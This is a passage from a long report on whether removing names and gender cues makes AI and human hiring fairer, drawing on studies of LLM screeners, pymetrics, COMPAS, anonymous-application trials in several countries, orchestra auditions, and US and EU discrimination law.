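The researchers then gave the models the redacted applications. In the 2024 version of the study, a classifier did somewhat worse on the redacted text but still predicted gender well. The published version used a larger embedding model, and redaction made little difference to the AUC. The larger model may have picked up cues that the smaller one missed.

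Redaction hardly changed selection rates either. Before redaction, GPT-3.5 gave the top rating to women more often than to men, but selected both at similar rates when the cut-off was 4 or 3. The pattern was much the same afterwards. With or without redaction, almost all of the eleven models had an impact ratio beyond the four-fifths threshold for at least one cut-off.

The evidence isn't strong enough to conclude that the models inferred gender from the remaining text and kept favouring women. The swap test found that names made a difference of only a few percentage points. If a woman's name raises the chance of a top rating of 5 from 22% to 24%, removing names changes the impact ratio by less than 0.1. Random variation could change the ratio more than that. With about 537 women and 264 men, and 23% of applicants getting a 5, it could fall between about 0.76 and 1.31 even if women and men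 were equally likely to get a 5. The models' ratings of the same application also varied by around half a point from run to run.

The remaining difference may also exist because the women who applied were better teachers on average. Nobody measured how well the applicants taught, so the fourth check is missing, and without it a persistent gap in selection rates has at least two explanations.

### Why a name swap can't detect the remaining bias

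Gaebler and colleagues point out that a system which deletes names will pass a name-swap test, but that the result gives only "limited assurances". Let b be the blinding step and f the screening model. If a woman's version w and a man's version m of an application differ only in what b removes, then

b(w) = b(m), and so f(b(w)) = f(b(m)).

The two scores are equal for every possible f, apart from random variation.

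Suppose a blinded model deducts ten points from any résumé that mentions netball, and that 30 of 100 women and none of 100 men mention it. Changing the name on a résumé from Anna to Adam doesn't change its score, whether or not it mentions netball, so a name-swap test shows no gap. Yet the penalty lowers women's average score by three points.

The name swap is still worth running after blinding, because a gap in scores would show that the filter had missed something. To test the model itself, the evaluator has to change the cues that survive blinding, and the new leakage classifier can suggest which ones. If the classifier relies on "netball", the evaluator can replace netball with football in some résumés and compare the scores. Changing one cue at a time may miss a model that reacts only to several cues together, so the evaluator should also change them in groups.

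This works for hobbies and phrasing, where two versions can describe an equally good applicant, but less well for a career gap or ten years as a nurse. Removing either of those changes the experience described as well as the gender cue, so a change in the score may be justified.

### Selection rates in each job

Selection rates reflect every cue at once, including those that nobody thought to swap. But pooling jobs can hide opposite gaps like those in the Bocconi experiment:

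| Job | Women recommended | Men recommended | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Reception | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 2.00, or 0.50 for men |
| Both together | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.00 |

The pooled ratio is perfect although the system disadvantages one gender in each job.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in real decisions. The paper studied pymetrics, whose software screens applicants by their play in online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and planning. The data covered about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model then labelled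 each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend".

The games contain no names or pronouns, and the company tries to remove bias from each model before using it. Its own researchers had earlier reported reassuring results from pooled data. Webster's *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) gives their female-to-male impact ratio as 0.98 across roughly 400,000 candidates.

Bommasani and colleagues calculated the ratios for each position and counted a position as having *adverse impact* on a group if its ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. They also corrected for the number of positions tested, which reduced the number flagged for Black applicants from 136 to 82.

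| Group | Applications recommended | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 55.1% | 1.75% | 0.56% |
| Men | 55.7% | 0.10% | 0.02% |
| Black applicants | 52.5% | 10.62% | 25.87% |
| White women | 58.2% | 0.36% | 0.67% |
| Black women | 53.0% | 8.48% | 43.84% |
| Black men | 52.0% | 9.67% | 35.43% |

For gender alone, the pooled figures were roughly right. Women's and men's overall recommendation rates differed by 0.6 percentage points, and only 17 positions had adverse impact on women. But 4,736 women applied to those positions, and about 1,200 more of their applications would have gone forward if the models had recommended these women at the men's rate.

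The hidden gaps were mainly racial. The overall rates for Black and white applicants were 52.5% and 58.3%, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Yet a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* illustrates this with an example in which gaps in warehouse and finance jobs cancel out in the same way.

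An audit that compares only women with men would also miss most of what happened to Black women. The 43.84% figure needs some care because the comparison is with the most often recommended of eight race and gender groups, which tends to be a higher standard than the best of two or four. Even so, the same standard flags less than 1% of white women's applications.

Over half of the applicants did not report their gender, so the true number of affected positions may be higher. The study also has no measure of job performance and no earlier version of the system to compare with, so it can't show whether withholding names helped. It does show that a system that receives no stated gender or race can pass a pooled audit and still have large gaps in individual jobs.

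This check is difficult for jobs with few applicants. If 20 women and 20 men apply and each has a 50% chance of being selected, the women's impact ratio will be below 0.8 nearly a quarter of the time. An employer can combine several rounds of hiring for the same job, or group jobs with nearly identical requirements. It should not combine warehouse and reception staff just to get a larger sample.

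### When blinding hurts women

Blinding can also create a disparity between groups, as it did for the car insurer that looked only at colour. Suppose the bookkeeping company stops rejecting everyone with a long career gap and instead uses a model to predict who will do well. As before, 100 men and 100 women apply, and 10 of the men and 40 of the women have a gap. Most of these women took time off to care for children, while most of these men lost a job for poor work. The model's only input is whether an applicant has a gap.

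| Applicants | Number | Would do well | Blind model's estimate | Estimate using gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men with a gap | 10 | 4 (40%) | 64% | 40% |
| Women with a gap | 40 | 28 (70%) | 64% | 70% |
| Men without a gap | 90 | 63 (70%) | 70% | 70% |
| Women without a gap | 60 | 42 (70%) | 70% | 70% |

Of the 50 people with a gap, 32 would do well, so the blind model gives each of them a 64% chance. The company shortlists anyone with at least 65%. It therefore rejects all 50 and shortlists 90 men and 60 women, an impact ratio of 0.67. The rejected applicants include 28 women who would have done well.

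A model that used gender would shortlist all the women and the 90 men without a gap. The impact ratio for men would be 0.90, and the company would miss only four good candidates instead of 32. But the model would fail a swap test badly, because changing the gender of a woman with a gap to male would lower her estimate from 70% to 40%. Blinding would count as a complete success if the swap test were the only measure.

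The size of the harm depends on the cut-off and on which gender the career gap misrepresents. At a cut-off of 60%, the blind model would accept everyone. If women with gaps did worse than men with gaps, a blind model would overestimate the women instead.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) examines COMPAS, a program used in American criminal justice to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS does not use gender to calculate its scores. In Broward County, Florida, over 60% of men with a score of seven reoffended, but fewer than half of the women with that score did. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. A judge who applied one cut-off to both would detain some women who posed less risk than men who went free. Some American jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, therefore use separate risk tools for women and men.

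What is true of criminal records may not be true of career gaps, but an employer can check for the same problem by comparing how well women and men with similar scores later perform. Scores are *calibrated* by gender if women and men with the same score do equally well on average. The blind bookkeeping model is not calibrated, because among the candidates it gives a 64% score, 70% of the women and 40% of the men do well.

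Calibration alone does not show that a process is fair. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that looks only at an applicant's neighbourhood and ignores income and credit history. If people of different races default equally often within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to refuse reliable borrowers in poorer areas. A hiring model can likewise be calibrated because it ignores the information that would distinguish good candidates.

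### Equal selection through irrelevant features

Some methods, such as adversarial training, use gender only during training. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) tested one such method, which aims for equal selection rates, and showed how it can reach them by favouring people who resemble a typical woman.

The researchers invented 2,000 job candidates. The imaginary employer had always hired on work experience alone, and men averaged 11 years of it and women five. Women had longer hair, which had never affected hiring. An ordinary model trained on these past decisions used experience and hired more men. The researchers then trained a model to equalise the hiring rates without seeing gender.

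Women's hiring rate ended up slightly above men's, but the model achieved this by giving credit for long hair. Several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, who would have been hired under the old practice, were not hired under the new one, while several long-haired men with less experience benefited.

No employer would knowingly include hair length, but a feminine writing style in a cover letter could have the same effect. A woman who writes "I led the team" might lose points relative to a man who writes "I loved supporting the team", even though the overall selection rates look excellent.

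A name swap would miss this, but swapping the irrelevant feature would expose it. The validity check should also detect it, because the model ranks some less experienced women above more experienced ones. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) warns that once people respond to the incentives such methods create, the methods risk amplifying the injustices they are meant to address. For example, Lipton and colleagues note that developers have an incentive to add features that predict gender but have nothing to do with the job, because doing so can make the method work better.

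They prefer to set a separate cut-off for each gender. This selects the strongest women and the strongest men without changing anyone's rank within their own group. The method is also transparent, but it uses gender directly in the decision, which employment law may forbid.

### When the past decisions are biased

All of this is harder if the model learns from unfair decisions. Lipton and colleagues tested that case using data on about 9,000 real applicants to a computer science master's programme at an American university. The university had admitted women and men at almost the same rate, but the researchers made the data unfair by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections, which lowered women's admission rate in the training data to about three quarters of men's.

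The researchers trained an ordinary model on these altered decisions without giving it gender, and it still selected women at only 0.71 times the rate of men. Withholding gender clearly did not correct for the gap in the training data. The other information predicted gender weakly, with an AUC of 0.59, so even modest leakage was compatible with a gap as large as the one in that data. Some of the model's gap may have other causes, and the researchers give no ratio for a model trained on the original decisions.

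The method that equalises rates without access to gender raised the ratio to 0.78 at most. It also changed 43 students from admitted to rejected, including five women whose other details resembled those of male applicants. With separate cut-offs, the researchers could bring the ratio close to 1 while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy.

Biased decisions also make the validity check unreliable. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women would do well in a job, and recruiters picked all 50 of those men but only 35 of those women. One model copies the recruiters exactly, using the gender cues that remained after blinding. Another picks all 100 people who would do well.

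| Model | Agrees with past decisions | Correct about performance |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the recruiters | 100% | 92.5% |
| Picks everyone who would do well | 92.5% | 100% |

An employer who measures validity by agreement with past decisions would choose the unfair model. The employer can first use ground truth regression to check those decisions for bias.

Corbett-Davies and Goel call the problem *label bias* and see no easy solution. As a partial remedy, they suggest predicting an outcome that people record more evenly, such as arrests for violence rather than for minor drug offences. An employer could predict the error rate in a bookkeeper's accounts rather than a manager's general impression, provided that women and men get comparable accounts.

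### Checking that the model can still choose

Another weakness of performance records is that they cover only people the employer hired. If a blinded model wrongly rejects women with career gaps, the records won't include their success elsewhere. The employer can give all applicants, or a random sample of them, a short work test and have people grade it without seeing names. It can then compare those grades with the model's scores before and after blinding. A work test measures only part of a job, but its results aren't limited to people who got through the old hiring process.

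Evaluators without such data can construct résumés whose correct order they already know. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this for 186 real job descriptions in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They wrote a résumé that met every requirement, then made a weaker version by removing required qualifications and a stronger one by adding preferred ones. A screening model should always choose the stronger of two résumés, which they call *criterion validity*. They don't use human ratings as the standard because recruiters also make mistakes and have biases.

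The test of *discriminant validity* used two versions of the same résumé, with the same qualifications but different wording and different signals of race and gender. A model that can call a tie should do so every time.

Claude Sonnet 4 chose the stronger résumé in 96% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, but many of the nine models scored below 95%. The models were less accurate when the candidates were close, and did not reliably rate equally qualified candidates as tied. For some jobs, such as software engineering, some models favoured women and Black candidates. Larger and newer models generally chose the stronger résumé more often, so models released since the study probably do better. These pairs are also an easy test, and choosing correctly between them doesn't show that a model can weigh five years of experience against a better degree, or that the listed qualifications predict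 good work.

The same pairs can also be used to judge blinding. If a model picks the stronger résumé 96% of the time before blinding and 80% afterwards, blinding has removed or garbled job-related information. Heavy deletion had this effect on the screening model in the IT résumé study.

Without this check, an incompetent system can appear fair. Webster tested eight AI platforms on matched résumés, then on résumés that did not fit the job or that contained misleading keywords. Several platforms that had seemed relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. A system that gives almost everyone the same score will show little or no gender gap. Webster calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality" and argues that audits should always test for both bias and competence.

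### The case for blinding

These failures don't justify leaving names in. A system that never receives stated gender can't use it directly. Corbett-Davies and Goel reject fairness through unawareness as a general standard because of cases like COMPAS, but an applicant who would have lost an interview because of her first name needs the protection it gives.

Blinding is also easy to verify, because an inspector can read what the model receives and search it for names, titles and pronouns. Checking that a model uses gender only to correct an error, as in the career-gap example, is harder because it also requires gender labels, performance records and agreement about which fairness measure is right. An employer could also claim to be correcting an error while using gender to reproduce an old preference, and an applicant would have little chance of finding out.

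Rozado, who tested LLMs on matched candidates, similarly argues that masking demographic details can reduce unfair treatment, but that employers still need to monitor results for each group. That seems right for names and pronouns, which almost never help to predict performance. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves accept that a developer can safely remove a protected trait that adds no predictive value.

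The case for blinding is weaker for features such as career gaps, where hiding gender can change what the rest of the application appears to mean. Even then, the employer has options other than using gender or rejecting 28 good bookkeepers. In the example, gender helped only because it was a proxy for the reason for the gap. If the company asked every applicant with a gap whether they had left their last job voluntarily, the model could separate most of the parents from most of the people dismissed for poor work. The company would then have to repeat the four checks, because the answers would also reveal something about gender.

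## Blinding when people make or share the decision

Most screening models pass a list of candidates to a recruiter, who may see names the model never received or guess an applicant's gender from the rest of the application. An employer therefore needs to know how blinding affects people's decisions as well as a model's scores. Researchers in several countries have tested this by hiding names from recruiters. Hiding names helped women in some experiments and hurt them in others, largely depending on which gender the recruiters had favoured before.

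### Anonymous applications in Sweden and France

Between October 2004 and June 2006, two districts of Gothenburg, Sweden, hid job applicants' names, gender and origin from hiring managers. Applicants filled in a form about their education and experience without naming their school or university. Managers received the full applications only after choosing whom to interview. *Do anonymous job application procedures level the playing field?* (Åslund and Nordström Skans, 2007) compares these districts with a third that kept its usual procedure. It uses data on 3,529 applicants for 109 job openings, mostly in schools, preschools, social services and health care.

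The table shows women's chances minus men's, in percentage points, after adjustment for qualifications.

| Stage | Usual applications | Anonymous applications | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | −6.0 | +2.8 | +8.8 |
| Job offer | −3.8 | +2.9 | +6.7 |
| Job offer, among people interviewed | −15.7 | +8.4 | +24.1 |

When applications were anonymous, women and men were about equally likely to get an interview, and the 2.8-point difference could easily be due to chance. The job-offer results are less certain because managers made only 167 offers.

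Interviewers could see every candidate's gender, so the anonymous form can't directly explain why women did so much better in interviews for the jobs in the last row. If managers in the comparison district had held women to a higher standard when choosing whom to interview, the women they met should have been stronger than the men and received more offers, but they received fewer. Managers in that district may have favoured men at every stage, in which case part of the gain in interviews may also reflect differences between the districts.

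The city did not choose the districts at random. Åslund and Nordström Skans defend the comparison by pointing out that the districts recruited from the same local labour market and that the hiring managers did not choose whether to take part. They also advise caution about the results for people who reached an interview.

The form also made it more important to have the type of education that the advertisement requested. The anonymous jobs attracted an average of 23 applicants, compared with 45 for the others, perhaps because the form took extra work. Anonymity was imperfect, since about 11% of the forms named a place of education and some applicants telephoned the manager. The results were similar when the researchers left out these applications.

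France ran a randomised trial of anonymous résumés in 2010 and 2011, described in J-PAL's *Discrimination à l'embauche et CV Anomymes, en France*. The public employment service invited firms with more than 50 employees to take part, and 1,005 (62%) agreed. The service selected suitable candidates, then randomly sent firms either ordinary résumés or ones without the candidate's name, address, gender, nationality, photograph, age, marital status or number of children. The researchers followed 1,268 candidates.

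*Anonymous job applications in Europe* (Krause, Rinne and Zimmermann, 2012) reports that women competing with men were more likely to hear back from employers when résumés were anonymous. About half of the vacancies had candidates of only one gender, so blinding could not change the gender balance in those. J-PAL gives hiring results for minority candidates but not for women.

Immigrants and residents of deprived neighbourhoods did worse relative to other candidates when résumés were anonymous. Their interview rate was 2.4 percentage points lower with ordinary résumés and 13 points lower with anonymous ones. The hiring gap also widened, by 3.7 points.

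*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) explains this partly by which firms volunteered. With ordinary résumés, participating firms were more likely to interview and hire minority candidates than firms that declined. Participating firms also gave less weight to career interruptions and other negative signals when they knew that a candidate came from a disadvantaged group. Anonymous résumés hid that information, so the firms could no longer make this allowance.

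The blind bookkeeping model in the previous section had the same problem with career gaps. A recruiter who knows that an applicant has children may excuse a gap that looks suspicious on an anonymous résumé. Women's higher callback rates in France suggest that losing this context was not the main effect of blinding on them there, but it could be at another employer.

### Employers that already favoured women

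The Australian government tested anonymous applications for senior posts. Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Going blind to see more clearly*, asked more than 2,100 public servants from 14 agencies to choose five of 16 invented candidates for an executive-level job. One group saw CVs with names. A second saw the same CVs with the gender of each name swapped, so that Gary Richards became Wendy Richards. A third saw CVs with numbers instead of names. This was in effect a swap test on people, with a blind condition added.

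A CV with a woman's name was 2.9% more likely to be shortlisted than the anonymous version, and one with a man's name was 3.2% less likely. The average candidate had a 5 in 16 chance, or 31.3%. If the percentages are relative to that, as the wording suggests, a woman's name raised the chance to 32.2% and a man's lowered it to 30.3%. Women would then lose about one place in every 14 shortlists if names were removed.

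The effect was larger for the one Indigenous candidate, who was 22.2% more likely to be shortlisted when identified as a woman than when anonymous. This was the only statistically clear result for a minority candidate. Human resources staff also showed a larger effect, favouring women by 9.0%, while reviewers in some agencies showed no significant preference. The participants had volunteered and knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful to appear fair. However, a separate survey found similar attitudes to diversity among other staff at the same level, and excluding the few participants who might have guessed the purpose did not change the results. Because the candidates were invented, the study has no results for interviews or hiring.

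Krause-Pilatus, Rinne and Zimmermann found the same pattern in a randomised experiment with new PhD economists who applied to a European research institution. Women were more likely than men to get an interview when applications were ordinary, but this advantage disappeared when they were anonymous.

In these cases, blinding makes the process fairer as judged by a swap test, but it may also leave fewer women on the shortlist. Hiscox and colleagues regard that as a setback because women made up 59.0% of the Australian public service in 2016 but only 42.9% of its most senior group. An employer that removes names needs to know whether it is aiming for a fairer process or for more women on the shortlist.

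### Mixed results in Germany

Five companies and three public administrations volunteered for a trial that Germany's Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency began in November 2010. For a year, they hid names, photographs, gender, age, nationality, disability and marital status until they had chosen whom to interview. Applications also gave the length of each job but not its dates, which makes career gaps harder to see.

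Krause and colleagues compared these applicants with people who applied to the same organisations under the usual procedure, earlier or at about the same time. The table shows the change in the chance of an interview, in percentage points, adjusted for recorded qualifications. It leaves out one hiring process with only 27 anonymous applicants and another that invited 93% of its anonymous applicants to interview.

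| Hiring process | Comparison group | Change for men | Change for women | Women's change minus men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Earlier applicants | −9.0 | −2.4 | +6.6 |
| 2 | Another region | −27.5 | −17.6 | +9.9 |
| 5 | Earlier applicants | −1.6 | +14.0 | +15.6 |
| 6 | A similar vacancy | +14.7 | +9.1 | −5.6 |
| 7 | A second, fictitious review | −4.9 | −11.3 | −6.4 |
| 8 | Previous year's applicants | +11.2 | +2.6 | −8.6 |
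| 8 | Same year, before blinding began | +0.5 | −14.4 | −14.8 |

The columns for men and women describe applicants without a migration background. The last column matters most for gender, because interviews may rise or fall overall for reasons unrelated to blinding, such as an employer having more vacancies in one year than in another.

Women's chances rose with blinding in processes 5 and 6, and Krause and colleagues suggest that this was because blinding removed discrimination against women. Process 6 does not support this explanation, because men's chances rose by more than women's, and women had been slightly ahead of men with ordinary applications. Process 5 fits it better, but the difference between women's and men's gains there could still be due to chance.

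The clearest evidence comes from process 8, which had 809 anonymous applicants with an average age of 20. Women had been 9.3 percentage points more likely than similar men to get an interview the year before, but their lead was less than one point with anonymous applications. Its row is the only one in which the difference between the change for women and the change for men is statistically significant at the usual level.

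The comparison data were of relatively poor quality, and the trial was too small to study job offers. The organisations were also unusual, since most had already taken steps to support minority groups. Krause and colleagues expect larger benefits from blinding among ordinary German employers, who may discriminate more.

The trial was more informative about practical matters. Blacking out details by hand was slow and led to mistakes, while a standard form worked well and made candidates easier to compare. Among applicants who used the form, 48% preferred anonymous applications and 31% preferred ordinary ones.

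### Predicting who will gain

Blinding removes the advantage of whichever gender recruiters favour. In several of these studies, that was the gender less common in the job. About 85% of the Gothenburg districts' employees were women, and men had the advantage under the usual procedure. Women were scarcer among senior Australian officials and at the economics institution, and recruiters in both cases favoured them. German process 8 fits this pattern less well, because 53% of its anonymous applicants were women. The pattern is a guess from a few cases, but it may help an employer decide where to look first.

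The employer can also measure its recruiters' gender preference before changing anything. It can adapt the Australian design by giving them past applications from outside their department, some with the applicant's original gender, some with the gender swapped and some with no gender shown. If recruiters rate the male and female versions equally, removing names will probably change little. As with a model, the employer should test each type of job separately.

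Official advice on anonymising applications varies. The British government's guidance *Reduce unconscious bias in CV screening* (2026) recommends anonymising CVs and asking people to give their experience in years, which can help those who took time off for unpaid care. The Australian *Gender equitable recruitment and promotion guide*, from WGEA, warns that anonymising résumés can have unintended consequences and suggests that employers consider anonymising work tests instead.

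### Orchestra auditions

The most famous evidence for blinding comes from orchestra auditions, a kind of work test. In the 1970s and 1980s, American orchestras began to put a screen between the jury and the musicians. Goldin and Rouse (2000), in *Orchestrating Impartiality*, found that the screen increased a woman's chances of advancing and being hired. According to Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the same name, the study used records from eight major orchestras between the late 1950s and 1995, covering 7,065 people and 588 audition rounds.

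Goldin and Rouse compared results for the same musician with and without a screen. Comparing all the women in blind auditions with all the women in non-blind ones would have been misleading, because less skilled women tended to enter the blind ones. But Goldin and Rouse's method only works for musicians who auditioned both ways, so the useful sample is much smaller than the full 7,065 musicians.

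The evidence is less certain than its fame suggests. Goldin and Rouse warned that some of their estimates had large standard errors and that one persistent effect ran in the opposite direction. *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*, a critique based on the published tables, places that effect in the semifinals. Among musicians who had entered both kinds of audition, women did worse behind a screen in that round but better in the preliminary and final rounds.

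The Jakarta Post's *Can blind auditions help women succeed?* (2019) reports that Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, could not work out how Goldin and Rouse had calculated an often-quoted increase of 50%. Goldin replied that the figure came from isolating cases that involved the same people. The College Fix's *New research pokes holes in famous study on gender bias* quotes Gelman's view that the data are "too noisy to form any strong conclusions".

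The Jakarta Post article accepts the criticism but points out that noisy data do not prove that screens had no effect or that juries did not discriminate. That seems right. The study is consistent with a real benefit for women, but its data are too noisy to give a reliable estimate of the size of that benefit.

Even if the original conclusion about blind auditions is correct, it also provides little evidence about anonymous résumés. An audition jury hears the candidate do the job from behind a screen, whereas a recruiter reads a description of past work. That description may already reflect unequal opportunities, and it contains many more gender cues than a violin solo.

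### Guessing gender from an anonymous application

Recruiters can use the gender cues that remain in anonymised applications. Foley and Williamson (2018), in *Does anonymising job applications reduce gender bias?*, interviewed 30 managers in two Australian public sector organisations that used anonymous applications. The managers inferred applicants' gender from implicit signals in the text, which could bring bias back into the decision. Interviews can't show how often the managers guessed correctly or whether their guesses changed who got the job.

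People can be very good at identifying a candidate's gender when the cues are strong. In the study of Singapore résumés with stereotypical hobbies, volunteers did this about as well as the best LLMs. Ordinary résumés are harder, but even a wrong guess can make a decision depend on gender. For example, a manager might wrongly assume that a man with a career gap is a mother and mark him down for that reason.

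An employer can run a leakage test on its recruiters. Each recruiter reads anonymised applications from past rounds and estimates the probability that each applicant is a woman, and the employer calculates the AUC as it would for a classifier. Recruiters should not do this for applicants they are choosing among, because guessing would draw their attention to gender. If recruiters guess well, a standard application form will probably help more than deleting more words, because it leaves less room for personal style.

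Foley and Williamson also recommend standard applications, or training managers to understand how stereotypes affect their judgement. They found that managers doubted whether anonymous recruitment worked but thought it made a good impression on potential applicants. Managers who already support diversity may resent it as a sign of distrust. In Gothenburg, 60% of the managers who had used anonymous applications viewed them negatively and 24% viewed them positively. Reluctant managers may have less reason to avoid guessing applicants' gender.

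### Recruiters who work with an algorithm

A recruiter and an algorithm working together could correct each other's faults or combine them. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared recruiters, algorithms and the two together at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. The search results hide names, photographs, dates of birth and gender.

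Since 2023, recruiters have first seen a list of 100 candidates recommended by an algorithm. They can consider these candidates and then search for more, or skip the list and only search. The study covered 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. Kaya and Bogers used people's self-reported gender or, where this was missing, the most common gender for their first name.

Their measure is *conditional demographic parity*, the ratio

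P(contacted | woman, Q) / P(contacted | man, Q),

where Q is the set of candidates under consideration. It works like an impact ratio, but can exceed 1 because it always divides women's rate by men's. In principle, Q can contain only qualified people. In the main results, it contains every CV available that month, so the ratio does not adjust for qualifications.

| Candidates | Average ratio |
|---|---|
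| The algorithm's top candidates, with no recruiter involved | 0.699 |
| People contacted when the recruiter skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
| People contacted when the recruiter considered the recommendations | 0.854 |
| Of these, people chosen from the recommendations | 0.791 |
| Of these, people found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters are fairer than the algorithm and that the combination of the two is fairest. They think seeing the recommendations may have influenced recruiters' later searches, because the ratio was 0.876 for searches made after seeing the list and 0.813 for searches made without it.

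The recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to consider the list, often based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed. The vacancies where they considered it may therefore have differed from the others from the start. The algorithm's lists provide a check, because it produced one for every vacancy before the recruiter decided. Its top candidates had an average ratio of 0.710 where recruiters considered the list and 0.699 over all vacancies, which implies about 0.68 where they skipped it. For the full lists of 100, the average was 0.659 where recruiters considered the list and about 0.61 where they skipped it.

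So a gap of roughly 0.03 to 0.05 existed before any recruiter acted. Based on the averages in the table, the advantage of combined recruiting over searching alone is 0.041, though the paper gives it as 0.063, the same as the difference between the two kinds of search. The mix of vacancies could therefore explain most or all of the 0.041 advantage. The difference between the two kinds of search is slightly larger, so some of it might be a real effect of seeing the list.

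The study also cannot show whether the order matters, because the recommendations always came first. Jobindex could test this by randomly assigning vacancies to one of three procedures: recommendations then a search, a search then recommendations, or a search alone.

A low ratio can also result from the mix of jobs. Suppose a database contains 900 female and 100 male nurses, and 100 female and 900 male electricians. Recruiters contact 10% of the nurses and, because more firms need electricians, 20% of the electricians. They contact 110 women and 190 men, a ratio of 0.58, although women and men in each occupation had the same chance of being contacted.

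That can't be the whole explanation at Jobindex. Kaya and Bogers calculated the ratio within each of 87 job categories, and in about 85% of them women were less likely than men to be contacted. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 in childcare, where most of the CVs were women's. In executive management, where most were men's, it was 1.39. These figures don't adjust for the qualifications of the people in each category.

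For vacancies where recruiters only searched, the ratio rose from 0.687 among the people they saw in search results to 0.813 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer attention led to fairer choices, and that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity. The search results concealed gender, so recruiters would have had to learn or guess it to do that deliberately. They may also have chosen people for some other quality that was more common among the women they saw.

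Contacting a larger proportion of women did not reduce the share of candidates who responded positively. Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired, so the results don't cover interviews or hiring.

Recruiters can also make biased choices from a gender-balanced list. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Peng and colleagues (2019) in which balancing the numbers of women and men on the lists people chose from reduced gender bias in some professions, but bias persisted in others where people had strong preferences. They also cite Dell'Acqua (2022), who found that experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had a high-quality AI to help them, apparently because the experienced recruiters stopped paying attention.

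### After employers learn who the applicants are

In the German and Swedish trials, blinding ended once managers had chosen whom to interview, so it could not prevent bias in the interviews.

Suppose 100 women and 100 men with equal qualifications apply for 12 jobs, and the employer interviews 40 of them. It interviews 16 women and 24 men when names are visible, and 20 of each when names are hidden. In both cases, interviewers are half as likely to offer a job to a woman as to a man.

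| | Women interviewed | Men interviewed | Women hired | Men hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names visible | 16 | 24 | 3 | 9 |
| Names hidden | 20 | 20 | 4 | 8 |

Blinding has helped one more woman get a job, but the employer still hires twice as many men as women. A report that covered only the shortlist would show perfect equality.

Gains at the interview stage may also disappear when employers make job offers. In Gothenburg, anonymous applications increased the interview chances of people of non-Western origin by about eight percentage points but brought no measurable increase in job offers. Krause and colleagues describe Dutch trials in which applicants with foreign names got fewer interviews than other applicants under the usual procedure, but job offers did not differ between the two groups, with or without anonymity. In France, by contrast, anonymity stopped recruiters from favouring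 people like themselves, and this effect persisted in the later stages of recruitment.

An employer can extend blinding beyond the shortlist by giving candidates a work test and having it graded by people who have not met the candidates. The programming interviews described earlier offer some support for this, because raters who saw only the code did not mark women down. The graders should record their scores before anyone discusses the interviews, so that an interviewer's impression can't influence the scores.

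The four checks from the previous section also need to cover the stages after blinding ends. For selection rates, the employer should calculate the shares of women and men who move from application to shortlist, from shortlist to interview, and from interview to offer. In the example above, when names are hidden, 20% of the women interviewed and 40% of the men interviewed receive offers, so the employer would know to examine its interviews rather than delete more words from the résumés.

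## What the law requires and forbids

American and European law both distinguish between treating people worse because of their sex and using a neutral practice that puts one sex at a disadvantage. Blinding mainly prevents the first, so an employer that removes every name can still break the law through the second. Using gender to correct an unequal result can also break the law.

### Two kinds of discrimination

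In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers from discriminating because of sex. Lawyers call this *disparate treatment*. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII also covers *disparate impact*, where a neutral practice harms one group more than another without good reason. The company had required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded more Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well.

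Congress put disparate impact into the statute in 1991. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), describes how such a claim proceeds:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

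The European Union's equal treatment directive of 2006 makes a similar distinction. *Direct discrimination* means treating someone less favourably because of sex. *Indirect discrimination* means using a neutral criterion that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Less favourable treatment related to pregnancy or maternity leave also counts as discrimination. A rule that penalises maternity leave is therefore harder to defend than one that penalises career gaps in general.

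American applicants who allege disparate treatment normally have to show intent, which European law doesn't require for direct discrimination. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California dismissed the claim that a software company had discriminated intentionally. Even if the company knew that its tools had unequal effects, that would not be enough to show intent.

### What each test can prove

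| Evidence | Different treatment | Unequal effects |
|---|---|---|
| Swap test | Shows that a gender cue changed the decision, though American applicants may also have to prove intent | Shows little about the overall gap between real applicants |
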